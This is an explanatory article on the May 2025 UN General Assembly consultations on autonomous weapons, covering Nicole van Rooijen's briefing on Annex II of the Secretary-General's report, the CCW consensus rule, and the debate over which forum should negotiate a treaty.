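# Nicole van Rooijen and the May 2025 New York consultations on autonomous weapons

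## Why the United Nations held talks on autonomous weapons in New York

On 12 and 13 May 2025 diplomats, campaigners and researchers met at United Nations headquarters in New York to discuss autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a person directing each attack. It was the first UN meeting in New York on that subject alone. Governments had been discussing it in Geneva since 2014 under an arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members take decisions by consensus. They had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, called the two-day New York meeting but gave it no power to negotiate.

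One of the speakers was Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. By May 2025 it had over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025), which gives its founding year as 2013 (other coalition documents give 2012). Van Rooijen joined in January 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots. Before that she spent over 15 years at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where, as she recounts in Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, she worked on protecting civilians in war, in the field and in high-level negotiations. ICCR's conference biography, *Nicole van Rooijen*, lists Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan among the places she worked. Her last post at the ICRC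 was head of protection for the Asia-Pacific region.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Van Rooijen (2025), in *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report on Autonomous Weapons*, defined an autonomous weapons system for the meeting as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. The ICRC uses nearly the same wording and several states have borrowed it, but states have not agreed on a legal definition.

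The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), in which Secretary-General António Guterres summarised governments' views, is the best guide to their positions before the meeting. They disagreed even about what to call the weapons. UN documents usually include the word "lethal", and some states wanted to keep it because it marks a system's capacity to kill. Several others objected that whether a weapon kills depends on how it is used, and that force can break the law without killing anyone. Governments also disagreed on whether a weapon must contain artificial intelligence to count as an autonomous weapon.

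The coalition's standard for such weapons is *meaningful human control*, which means that people must direct the use of force closely enough to remain responsible for it. How closely they must direct it is disputed. Governments told Guterres that the people in charge need to know what the weapon can do and where they are sending it. They should also be able to restrict its targets, area of operation and running time, and to interrupt it or switch it off. The report also includes the view that there should be no single standard of control. Robert in den Bosch gave an example of the problem in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, his briefing to the New York meeting as chair of the Geneva expert talks. He said that an operator taking a device out of its box before use probably doesn't count as human intervention, but that the experts still had to decide where the line falls and how to describe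 it.

Most proposals for a treaty follow a *two-tier approach*, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. A weapon that fires at any person its sensors detect would be prohibited because it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. A missile-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would be regulated, under rules that might limit its types of target or how long it runs. Several states, however, would not count such systems as autonomous weapons. They argue that the systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic, and that armed forces have used them for decades without legal controversy.

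Systems designed to target people are among the harder cases in between. Several states and the ICRC would prohibit all of them, including any that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, Elizabeth Minor (2024) pointed out that the draft text under discussion in Geneva did not explicitly address such weapons. She regards this as the draft's crucial omission.

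### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW dates from 1980 and consists of a framework treaty and, so far, five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or its effects. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone had used it. Any party may propose a further protocol, so a treaty on autonomous weapons could in principle come about that way. In May 2025 the convention had 128 parties, including all the major military powers, but roughly a third of the UN's members had not joined.

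In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which began work in 2017. At their annual meeting, the parties decide what the group may do and how long it may meet. According to UNODA, they gave it ten days for 2025, with one week in March and another in September. States outside the convention, the ICRC and campaign groups can attend as observers, but only the parties can make decisions.

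At the time of the New York meeting, the group was working under a mandate agreed in 2023 to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draw up the possible contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. In den Bosch kept these elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The group had until the convention's review conference at the end of 2026 to report, though the parties had asked it to finish sooner if it could.

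Consensus matters most when the parties decide whether to move from discussion to treaty negotiations, because they must first adopt a mandate to negotiate. If one party objects, the others cannot outvote it, so they either weaken the proposal until the party stops objecting or drop it. At the 2021 review conference, most countries called for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that states must follow once they join. A few major military powers objected. According to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), the conference settled for a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Human Rights Watch (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly blocked a negotiating mandate.

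A single state can hold up procedure in the same way. When the parties met in November 2024, Russia blocked adoption of the rules of procedure, and delegates spent much of the first day trying to resolve this. They eventually continued informally, with the livestream off, as Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) describes.

No written rule clearly requires consensus. In *Majorities, Not Consensus*, the Hamburg political scientist Elvira Rosert (2021) traces the practice to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings treated that as a precedent. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that it was not binding and that the parties could choose another procedure. The parties have kept consensus anyway, which gives every member what Rosert calls a de facto veto. Supporters of bans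 on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions met the same obstacle and concluded treaties elsewhere.

### From the first resolution to the meeting

The General Assembly, by contrast, includes all 193 UN members and decides by majority vote, so one state cannot block a resolution. Its resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can commission a report, convene a meeting or open treaty negotiations. Any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

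Austria had tested opinion in the UN General Assembly in October 2022 with a joint statement on autonomous weapons on behalf of 70 states. In 2023 Guterres called for a treaty by 2026, and that October he repeated the call with the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. The Assembly adopted a cautious first resolution on the subject in December. Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back, but it did not mention treaty negotiations.

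UN members vote on each disarmament resolution twice, first in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all members also sit, and then in the full Assembly, known as the plenary. People often confuse the two vote counts.

| Resolution | Vote | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | First Committee | 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 78/241 | Plenary | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
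| 79/62 | First Committee | 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 79/62 | Plenary | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |

*The story so far*, a timeline by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, gives the 2023 committee figures, and Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) gives both sets of figures for 2024. Absences explain most of the apparent drop in support between the two votes of 2023. The UN General Assembly's voting record shows that 26 members did not vote in the plenary, compared with 16 in the committee.

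Guterres's report, UN document A/79/88, came out in August 2024. It drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, by Human Rights Watch's count, and a second annex reproduced replies from bodies other than states. On the main question, several governments wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, while several others thought existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The report also records the military case for these weapons: greater precision, less risk to a country's own forces, and fewer errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

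In his own conclusions, Guterres wrote that machines with the power and discretion to kill people were "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and that international law should ban them. He asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other types. States had not adopted his deadline. The expert group also had a 2026 deadline, but it was for a report on the elements of a possible instrument, not a finished treaty.

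The New York meeting originated in one sentence near the end of the report, where Guterres suggested that states "could consider holding informal consultations" on the matters it raised. In the same passage, he urged the convention's parties to complete their work in Geneva and other states to join them there.

### What resolution 79/62 allowed

Austria took up the suggestion with 26 co-sponsors. The UN General Assembly adopted their text as resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which set up the meeting in two of its operative paragraphs (the numbered ones that contain decisions).

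Paragraph 7 provides for the Assembly to convene "open informal consultations" in 2025 to consider the Secretary-General's report and to further understanding of the issues. Participants could raise matters that the Geneva experts had not discussed in detail, which gave human rights and ethics more room than they had in Geneva. But they were to do so "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate and in a way that supported it. Paragraph 9 provides for a two-day meeting in New York, open to the "full participation" of all member and observer states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry. Neither paragraph provides for negotiating or adopting a text. The preamble notes Guterres's repeated calls for a treaty but does not endorse them.

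Much of the rest of the resolution concerns the expert group in Geneva. The Assembly encouraged all states to take part in the group's work, called on the group to finish, preferably by the end of 2025, and invited its chair to brief the New York meeting. It also asked for the consultations to follow a session of the group if possible, and they were held in May, after the March session. The Assembly kept the subject on the agenda for its own next session, where it adopted a third resolution, 80/57.

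Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Russia had also opposed paragraphs 7 and 9 of the draft when the First Committee voted on them separately. It explained its opposition in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), calling the consultations a parallel track that could undermine the expert group. China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among the fifteen countries that abstained.

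The coalition had hoped for a mandate to negotiate, and it blamed a few governments for the result. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) attributes the change to "a small number of highly-militarised states" that demanded a narrower text, but does not name them. Stop Killer Robots' *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2024), a statement from later that November, adds that most of them had a "vested interest" in developing autonomous weapons. Minor attributes the two-day limit to "a concerted push" by states that opposed talks outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch writes that the resolution contains no negotiating mandate because a small number of states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed one.

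All of these accounts come from campaigners who wanted a stronger resolution, and Human Rights Watch co-founded the coalition. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian Foreign Ministry's director of disarmament and one of the text's main architects, supports part of what they say. He told Klare that he regretted both the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on regulation, though Klare's article does not report whom he held responsible. The United States is not among the three states that voted against the resolution or the fifteen that abstained, so the voting lists can't be used to check the charge against Washington. If Human Rights Watch is right, American opposition influenced the text while it was still a draft.

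## Who came, and how Stop Killer Robots took part

Officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025), and at least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW. At most 72 parties to the convention therefore attended. The total of 96 is about half the UN's membership of 193, though it may include one or two observer states, such as the Holy See, which attended and spoke.

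Two of the convention's 128 parties, Palestine and the Holy See, are UN observers rather than members, so 126 UN member states are inside the convention and 67 are outside. At least 24 of those 67 (over a third) attended, compared with at most 72 of the 128 parties (56 per cent). The New York consultations included states that have no vote in Geneva, but up to three-quarters of the delegations came from states that already have one.

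The session-by-session list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) includes 39 states, far fewer than the 96 that attended. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which belongs to the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

### The two days, session by session

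Adedeji Ebo, deputy to the UN's disarmament chief, opened the meeting on Monday 12 May, followed by video messages from Guterres and Spoljaric. "There is no place for lethal autonomous weapon systems in our world," Guterres told delegates, according to a UN news story republished as Scoop's *‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant’* (2025). Spoljaric's message, published as the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), was more diplomatic. She thanked the chair of the Geneva expert group for a rolling text that was "taking shape as a sound basis for negotiations", and asked delegates to think about how to start negotiating "in the United Nations, in the CCW, and in other settings". Human Rights Watch and the coalition report that she and Guterres repeated their call for a treaty by 2026. In her published text, she recalls their joint appeal of 2023 but gives no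 deadline.

Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador and chair of the First Committee, spoke next, followed by Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba. The working sessions then ran as follows. The last column gives the number of states that spoke, including the Holy See but not the European Union.

| Session | Day | Briefers | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva expert group | 12 May | Robert in den Bosch, chair | 22 |
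| Secretary-General's report | 12 May | René Holbach, UN disarmament office; Nicole van Rooijen | 3 |
| Legal | 12 May | Alex Moorehead, UN human rights office; Laura Bruun, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 9 |
| Humanitarian | 12 May | Nathalie Weizmann, UN humanitarian office; Brady Mabe, ICRC | 9 |
| Security | 13 May | Ioana Puscas, UN Institute for Disarmament Research; Delphine Schantz, UN Office on Drugs and Crime | 15 |
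| Technological | 13 May | Nayat Sánchez Pi, French digital research institute in Chile; Shimona Mohan, UN Institute for Disarmament Research | 8 |
| Ethical | 13 May | Thompson Chengeta, Liverpool John Moores University; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 10 |
| Regional and global initiatives | 13 May | States that had hosted or joined them | 7 |

The session on the expert group drew the most speakers, including the large military powers. China, India, Israel and the United States spoke only there, and Russia spoke there and at the legal session. Australia read a joint statement for 21 states, 17 of them European, opposing a process outside the expert group. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the states.

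After that, governments that want a treaty did most of the talking. Austria, El Salvador and Ireland spoke in all five thematic sessions. The broader agenda gave human rights and ethics the time they had not had in Geneva, but it achieved less because the states most able to build these weapons mostly did not join in.

In the legal discussion, Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the states worried about who would be held responsible for an unlawful attack. It is hard to prosecute an operator who could not have foreseen what the machine would do, and civil claims against its developers also face obstacles. Algeria argued that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life because they take human judgement out of the decision to kill.

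Proliferation came up repeatedly, especially in statements by countries of the Global South, which feared that armed groups would get the weapons and that wars would become easier to start. Ray Acheson (2025) reports in *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* that Malawi's delegate raised discrimination, warning that algorithms would be a "catalyst of wanton killing" driven by hatred of people's race or gender. Acheson writes for Reaching Critical Will and openly supports a ban.

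There was some disagreement about remedies. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested using larger and more inclusive datasets to address algorithmic bias. Acheson objects that this would give armed forces and police even more personal data without people's consent. Privacy International, a campaign group, asked how the developers of such systems acquire their data. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts that belongs to the coalition, told delegates that generative AI systems produce false outputs because of how they are built, so people can manage these errors but never eliminate them. A few delegations thought states needed only to apply existing humanitarian law faithfully.

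Ebo closed the meeting on Tuesday, and delegates adopted no text.

### The coalition's delegation and its statements

Stop Killer Robots prepared for the meeting with an April policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which gives delegates background on the weapons and the Geneva talks. In it, the group asks for a treaty that would rule out automated killing and keep people meaningfully in control whenever force is used.

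The coalition also paid for campaigners to attend. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 sponsored campaigners from 16 countries. Nine of the countries are in Africa (Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe), Asia (Kazakhstan, Lebanon and Sri Lanka) or Latin America (Argentina and Colombia). The other seven are Australia, Austria, Canada, Ireland, Portugal, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For the Geneva talks that year, the coalition sponsored campaigners from ten countries, four of them in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

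According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states to have...*, ten of the coalition's member organisations took the floor: Amnesty International, Article 36, the coalition's Sri Lankan campaign, Human Rights Watch, the InterAgency Institute, ICRAC, PROTECTION, the Latin American network SEHLAC, the Paraguayan group TEDIC and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. On Reaching Critical Will's list, campaign groups and academic bodies spoke from the floor 34 times, and 23 of those contributions came from the coalition and these members. Most civil society contributions therefore came from one campaign, though its members had different specialisms.

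Over lunch on the first day, the coalition and Austria's UN mission held a side event in Conference Room 8. It centred on *A Hazard to Human Rights*, a new report that Human Rights Watch had written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report contends that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, in peacetime as well as in war, along with the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Speakers from the coalition, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the ICRC also discussed technologies already in use that could become components of these weapons, such as remote biometric surveillance and predictive tools. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs posted a notice describing the event as covering the "urgent need" for a treaty.

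The coalition spoke from the floor in its own name three times, in the humanitarian, ethical and regional sessions, and published two of the statements. Both are dated 12 May, although Reaching Critical Will places those sessions on 13 May.

The ethics statement, whose speaker Stop Killer Robots does not name, focused on weapons that target people. Its main idea was "digital dehumanisation", which means reducing people to data that is then used in ways that harm them. The speaker said that such a weapon senses a collection of data points rather than a person, and that biased data would make matters worse for groups that already suffer discrimination. The speaker also pointed to reports from Gaza and Ukraine of weapons with worrying levels of autonomy, and closed by invoking "the dictates of the public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens clause, a provision of humanitarian law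 meant to protect people in cases that no treaty rule covers.

Marit Seyer of Stop Killer Robots' Austrian campaign gave the second statement, which the coalition published as *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025). She counted more than 120 states in favour of a treaty. She gave particular credit to declarations by Latin American and Caribbean states, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) and the West African bloc ECOWAS, and she praised the conference Austria hosted in April 2024. She then asked for another meeting in New York and a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026.

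### Van Rooijen's summary of Annex II

While her colleagues took part from the floor, van Rooijen was one of two briefers assigned in the UN programme to introduce Guterres's report. Holbach, a UN official, summarised the main text and Annex I, which contains the governments' replies. Van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, summarised Annex II, which contains the 29 replies from everyone else, including her own campaign's.

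In a speech published as Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), van Rooijen summarised the contributions by type of contributor. The ICRC wanted new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the others. Regional organisations, she said, feared that the weapons would widen military and technological inequality, destabilise their regions and draw money away from health care and education, and many wanted a treaty. Civil society groups objected on grounds of human rights, accountability, dignity and discrimination, and some warned of accidental nuclear escalation. Scientists doubted that AI systems could make the context-dependent judgements that the laws of war require, and asked for rigorous testing and enforceable technical standards. Industry's views varied,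 but "a number of industry representatives" supported clearer international standards.

From all this she drew five "common core principles":

1. People must keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons.
2. Responsibility stays with people, and any use of lethal force must be traceable, explainable and legally justifiable.
3. No weapon may operate in a way that violates humanitarian or human rights law.
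4. Machines must not make life-and-death decisions.
5. States need a legally binding instrument, because voluntary norms are useful only as interim steps.

The title of the annex in UN General Assembly document A/79/88 lists international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, the scientific community and industry. The annex has only two headings, one for the ICRC's single reply and one for 28 replies from civil society. It contains no replies from companies, trade associations or regional organisations. At least 15 of the 29 replies came from the Stop Killer Robots coalition or its members.

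The missing industry replies are the most serious problem for her summary. The closest the annex comes to one is a paragraph headed "Industry Perspectives" in the reply from Africa Teen Geeks, a South African non-profit that teaches children computing. It sets out what arms makers ought to do, such as follow international standards and work with governments on guidelines, but not what any of them think. Van Rooijen also told delegates that industry worried that market incentives would work against human rights unless regulation was clear, but no company in Annex II expresses that worry. Even if her account of industry were right, a company could support technical standards without supporting a treaty, and might well prefer standards as a way to avoid one.

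There may be a better explanation for her reference to regional organisations. Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), from the coalition's own research project, counts 91 replies in all and groups submissions from CARICOM and ECOWAS with those from states. CARICOM did call for a binding treaty, so van Rooijen may have been drawing on material outside the annex she was there to summarise. Another possible source, inside the annex, is a joint reply from TEDIC and other Paraguayan organisations. It lists technological inequality, a widening gap in military power and regional tension as dangers for the Global South, which is close to her own list. By the same count, 33 replies came from bodies other than states and regional organisations, four more than the annex contains, so a late industry submission can't be ruled out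 either.

Van Rooijen arguably undersold her case when she described the scientists' position. She credited them with wanting tests, documentation and standards, but did not say that they wanted a treaty. ICRAC, whose members include specialists in robotics and AI, has the best claim to be a scientific voice in the annex. In its reply, it asks outright for a binding treaty and says that codes of conduct and political declarations "are not enough". But ICRAC is also a member of the coalition, and a sentence from its reply appears almost word for word in the coalition's ethics statement. Its support for a treaty is therefore not independent confirmation of the coalition's position, though this does not make its technical arguments wrong.

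The fifth principle fairly summarises the replies' position on a treaty. All but one call for binding international rules of some kind, although the reply from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War covers only nuclear command and control. The exception is the PEAC Institute, which considers whatever the UN decides on these weapons "irrelevant" because, in its view, the real problem is the thinking that leads to war. But van Rooijen overstated the range of people behind the agreement. She described the principles as common to "diverse stakeholder voices", when most of the voices were campaigners and more than half belonged to one coalition.

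The first principle also obscures a difference with the ICRC. In its reply, the ICRC explains that humanitarian law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon at every stage of its use. In the ICRC's view, a treaty could be based on that idea without explicitly requiring "human control". Van Rooijen's version, control over the critical functions of weapons, is closer to the coalition's own standard.

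Through most of the speech, contributors "highlight", "warn" or "note", but at the fifth principle she moves from summary to advocacy. The subject changes to "we", and she declares that the time has come to negotiate and adopt a treaty. Soon afterwards she says that Guterres "rightly" called for one by 2026. From this point on, a delegate who had not read the annex could not have told whether she was reporting 29 replies or speaking for her organisation.

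Van Rooijen did not report that the replies disagreed about where to negotiate. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation, wrote that the expert group offered the most realistic route to a treaty by 2026, and that opening a parallel process while the group was still working was unlikely to succeed. Several other replies, including the coalition's, asked for negotiations through the General Assembly. Near the end, van Rooijen warned that the spread of autonomous weapons had "profoundly altered the strategic landscape" since international talks began and had raised the risks of inaction. The Centre's reply makes the same point in similar words and much the same order, so she seems to have drawn on its assessment while leaving out its advice to stay in Geneva.

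Acheson's editorial, published two days after the meeting, used the sentence in a way the Centre probably did not want. It quotes the sentence as the coalition's own warning, in a passage about the expert group's lack of progress. It also reprints all five principles to support the claim that the world, as well as most states, wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

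## The case for including states outside the Geneva convention

Van Rooijen ended her New York briefing by asking delegates to work on clear international rules "in an inclusive manner". In the speech, which Stop Killer Robots published, she named no forum for this work and did not mention the states outside the CCW. Sawaya (2025) interviewed her for UN News as the meeting ended, in *'Political courage' urgently needed to address 'killer robots'*. In UN News's written story on the meeting, she called the growing agreement on a two-tier approach a "huge improvement", but said that "we are not yet negotiating" and added, "That is a problem." She also noted that autonomous weapons were becoming cheaper to develop, which raised the risk of their spreading to more states and armed groups.

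Cheaper autonomous weapons give even governments that will never build them a reason to care about the rules. In these remarks, van Rooijen complained that the talks had no power to negotiate, while the coalition she leads, Stop Killer Robots, argued explicitly about who should take part. In November 2024 it called for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". At the New York meeting, Marit Seyer said on its behalf that "every voice must be at the table" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). She thanked states whose efforts had moved the subject beyond Geneva and "into the broader international arena where it belongs".

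The 2024 slogan combines two separate demands, open membership and an end to the veto. If the 67 UN members outside the CCW all joined, each would gain a full seat and, under the consensus rule, a veto. The present parties could also give up consensus without admitting anyone. Most of the governments that opposed a second forum responded to the demand for open membership and said less about the veto.

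### Seats for every state

Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the meeting that all UN members should help shape the rules, whatever their size or technical ability, because "the risks are global and so must be the response". Human Rights Watch quotes him in support of its view that the General Assembly is the more inclusive forum. Sierra Leone is already a party to the CCW, so Kabba was asking for other governments to be included.

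The usual reply is that these states can already attend the Geneva expert talks. In den Bosch told delegates that states outside the convention were "most welcome" there as observers, and that it would be even better if they joined the convention. According to the Australian Mission to the United Nations, Australia made the same offer on behalf of 21 states and welcomed Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago as the newest parties. The Russian Foreign Ministry had been blunter in its explanation of vote the previous November, calling inclusivity a "pretext" for starting parallel talks and arguing that the expert group was already open to states outside the convention.

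Observers take an active part in the Geneva talks. In den Bosch credited them, both states and campaign groups, with a crucial role in the group's progress. For example, three observer states, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, associated themselves with Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 39 parties that considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

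Kiribati's case also shows the limits of observer status. In the General Assembly, it co-sponsored resolution 79/62 and had a vote on it. In Geneva, it could add its name to Brazil's statement, but it could not help the parties adopt a negotiating mandate and would have had no say if they had adopted a bad one. It spoke in three sessions in New York, although that meeting had no decisions to make.

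Observers can also have their participation challenged. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes how Russia and India tried to keep campaign groups out of the discussion of a draft report in July 2022, interrupting one group as it spoke. Many states, including the United States, defended the campaigners, and the chair let them continue. Four months earlier, Russia had refused to adopt the agenda, and the Geneva group spent three of its five days in informal sessions behind closed doors. The first dispute concerned campaigners, not observer states, and both took place under an earlier chair. On 28 May 2025, two weeks after the New York meeting, Human Rights Watch (2025) thanked in den Bosch for the chance to discuss his draft "in an inclusive forum", meaning the Geneva group's online consultations. Some of this is diplomatic courtesy, but it makes the Geneva group harder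 to describe as closed.

Joining the convention would completely solve the problem of status. It would also give a small state a veto, which on paper is more power than its single vote in the Assembly. Russia (2025) also favours this course, and called for the "universalization" of the convention in October 2025. But a veto only lets a government block a decision, so it would not help a Pacific island state that wants a treaty.

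The absence of states outside the CCW also does not explain why negotiations had not begun. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), 76 states had said by September 2026 that they supported moving to negotiations, and all but six of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 states were a majority of the parties, but the veto stopped negotiations from starting. The count may understate support among states outside the convention, since they have less reason to announce a view on what it should do next.

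### The veto

In 2022 Human Rights Watch told governments to give up on negotiating in the CCW. It blamed the consensus rule above all, along with the lack of a common purpose and deadlines, and the pressure on campaign groups. Every party has a veto, but in its view the rule favours the major military powers because they are more likely to use their veto alone, for political and strategic reasons.

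Several governments brought similar frustrations to New York. In *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, Acheson (2025) reports that Brazil complained of a "diminishing culture of consensus", in which states behave as if they had a unilateral veto over the substance of talks and even agendas. Costa Rica warned that the chance to regulate the weapons in advance was "closing faster than our diplomatic processes are moving". Egypt asked whether delegates were chasing a moving target with an outdated mandate, which it described as almost a decade old. The parties created the group in 2016 but agreed its current mandate in 2023. This error doesn't affect Egypt's broader point that weapons had developed much faster than diplomacy.

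None of this was a call to abandon Geneva. Egypt acknowledged the expert group's role. Brazil had chaired the group in 2022 and 2023, and in a later paper for the CCW parties, Brazil (2025) wrote that it "remains actively engaged" there while still seeking a binding treaty. Brazil objected to how some states used consensus, which leaves open the possibility of their using it better.

Australia, speaking for the 21 states, made the most developed case against a second forum. It argued that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards", because the group had already done years of work and had the military, technical and legal experts to continue it. Australia also thought the group offered the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept. The 21 included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

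The 21 states agreed on the forum but not on what it should produce, so their shared position should not be read as opposition to a treaty. Nine of them (Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden) also joined Brazil's statement four months later, declaring themselves ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW". By contrast, Australia's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, as summarised by Stop Killer Robots (2024), supported neither a parallel process nor, for the time being, negotiations on a binding instrument.

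Acheson lists Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States as objecting to any "parallel" work in New York. South Korea had also joined the Australian statement. The United States took the same position later in 2025, when it told other governments that the expert group was "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons.

Israel had gone further and defended consensus itself. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, it argued that a consensus-based forum with wide participation "promotes inclusivity", and that initiatives without those features risked duplicating and fragmenting the work. The coalition uses the word in almost the opposite sense, calling a forum inclusive if every state can join and none can block the rest, while Israel means that no participating state can be outvoted. Israel's definition suits a state that expects to be in the minority, but it has some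 merit, because rules that a majority adopts over the objections of the states they are supposed to restrain may not restrain them.

How much weight these objections deserve depends on what each government wants from the talks. Israel wrote in the same submission that existing law provides a sufficient framework, and Russia holds that the law does not need modernising. On the day the New York meeting opened, a Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters, in a story carried by the Cyprus Mail, "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient," and added that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones. All three governments would presumably resist a treaty in any forum, so their preference for Geneva, where they can block one, is poor evidence about where a good treaty could be made. Nine states want negotiations and still prefer Geneva, and their preference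 is much better evidence.

The coalition's alternative also has a weakness, because majority voting would help supporters of a treaty only if they were willing to outvote countries whose support they want. The coalition coined "blockable by none" when it complained that resolution 79/62 had been weakened. That happened in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The sponsors could have put a stronger text to the vote, but they evidently preferred a large majority and a text that fitted the Geneva group's mandate.

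States may be able to widen participation without leaving the convention. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, a policy paper published by Stop Killer Robots in August 2026, draws attention to Article 8. A state or group of states can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently 65 or more, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the convention. The 70 parties that supported negotiations a month later would be enough, but some of them might not be willing to use a majority to force negotiations on Russia and the United States. The paper also doesn't explain how the conference would adopt a protocol. The parties have treated the convention's own adoption without a vote as a precedent, so any state could again have a veto when the protocol came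 up for adoption.

By then the coalition cared less about the venue than it had in 2024. It told states that the procedure or forum was "less important than starting the process itself".

### Policing, borders and human rights

Seyer also argued for including every state because autonomy in weapons "will not be confined to the battlefield" and would affect law enforcement and border control as well. A country that expects no war might reasonably stay out of a convention on weapons of war, but it still has police and borders, and its citizens cross other countries' borders.

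In her briefing, van Rooijen also reported Amnesty International's view on policing. Police use force almost entirely against people, so a ban on autonomous weapons that use sensors to profile and target people would rule out nearly all police use, even if the treaty did not mention the police. Amnesty also considers such use inherently unlawful, because the standards for police force depend on nuanced human judgement.

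The argument depends on a treaty that applies in peacetime, which is where the Geneva talks are weakest. A ban that was only a rule of humanitarian law would not cover police dispersing a protest. Human Rights Watch says more generally that the CCW has concentrated narrowly on the military, legal and technological aspects of the weapons under humanitarian law. In den Bosch largely conceded this when he told the New York meeting that outside initiatives took up topics his group did not discuss, or not in detail. He attributed this to a narrow mandate, the urgency of the work and the few meeting days each year.

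Some governments see the narrowness as an advantage. Israel values the CCW as a forum centred on humanitarian law, with the expertise to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. It also maintains that no rule of international law requires "human control" over weapons. Russia objected to what it called the resolution's "unwarranted emphasis" on human rights and ethics.

They later got much of what they wanted. Brazil and its partners endorsed the Geneva draft in September 2025, describing it as strengthening compliance with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. The final text of September 2026 covers only humanitarian law and omits ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch attributes these and other cuts to states including Russia and the United States.

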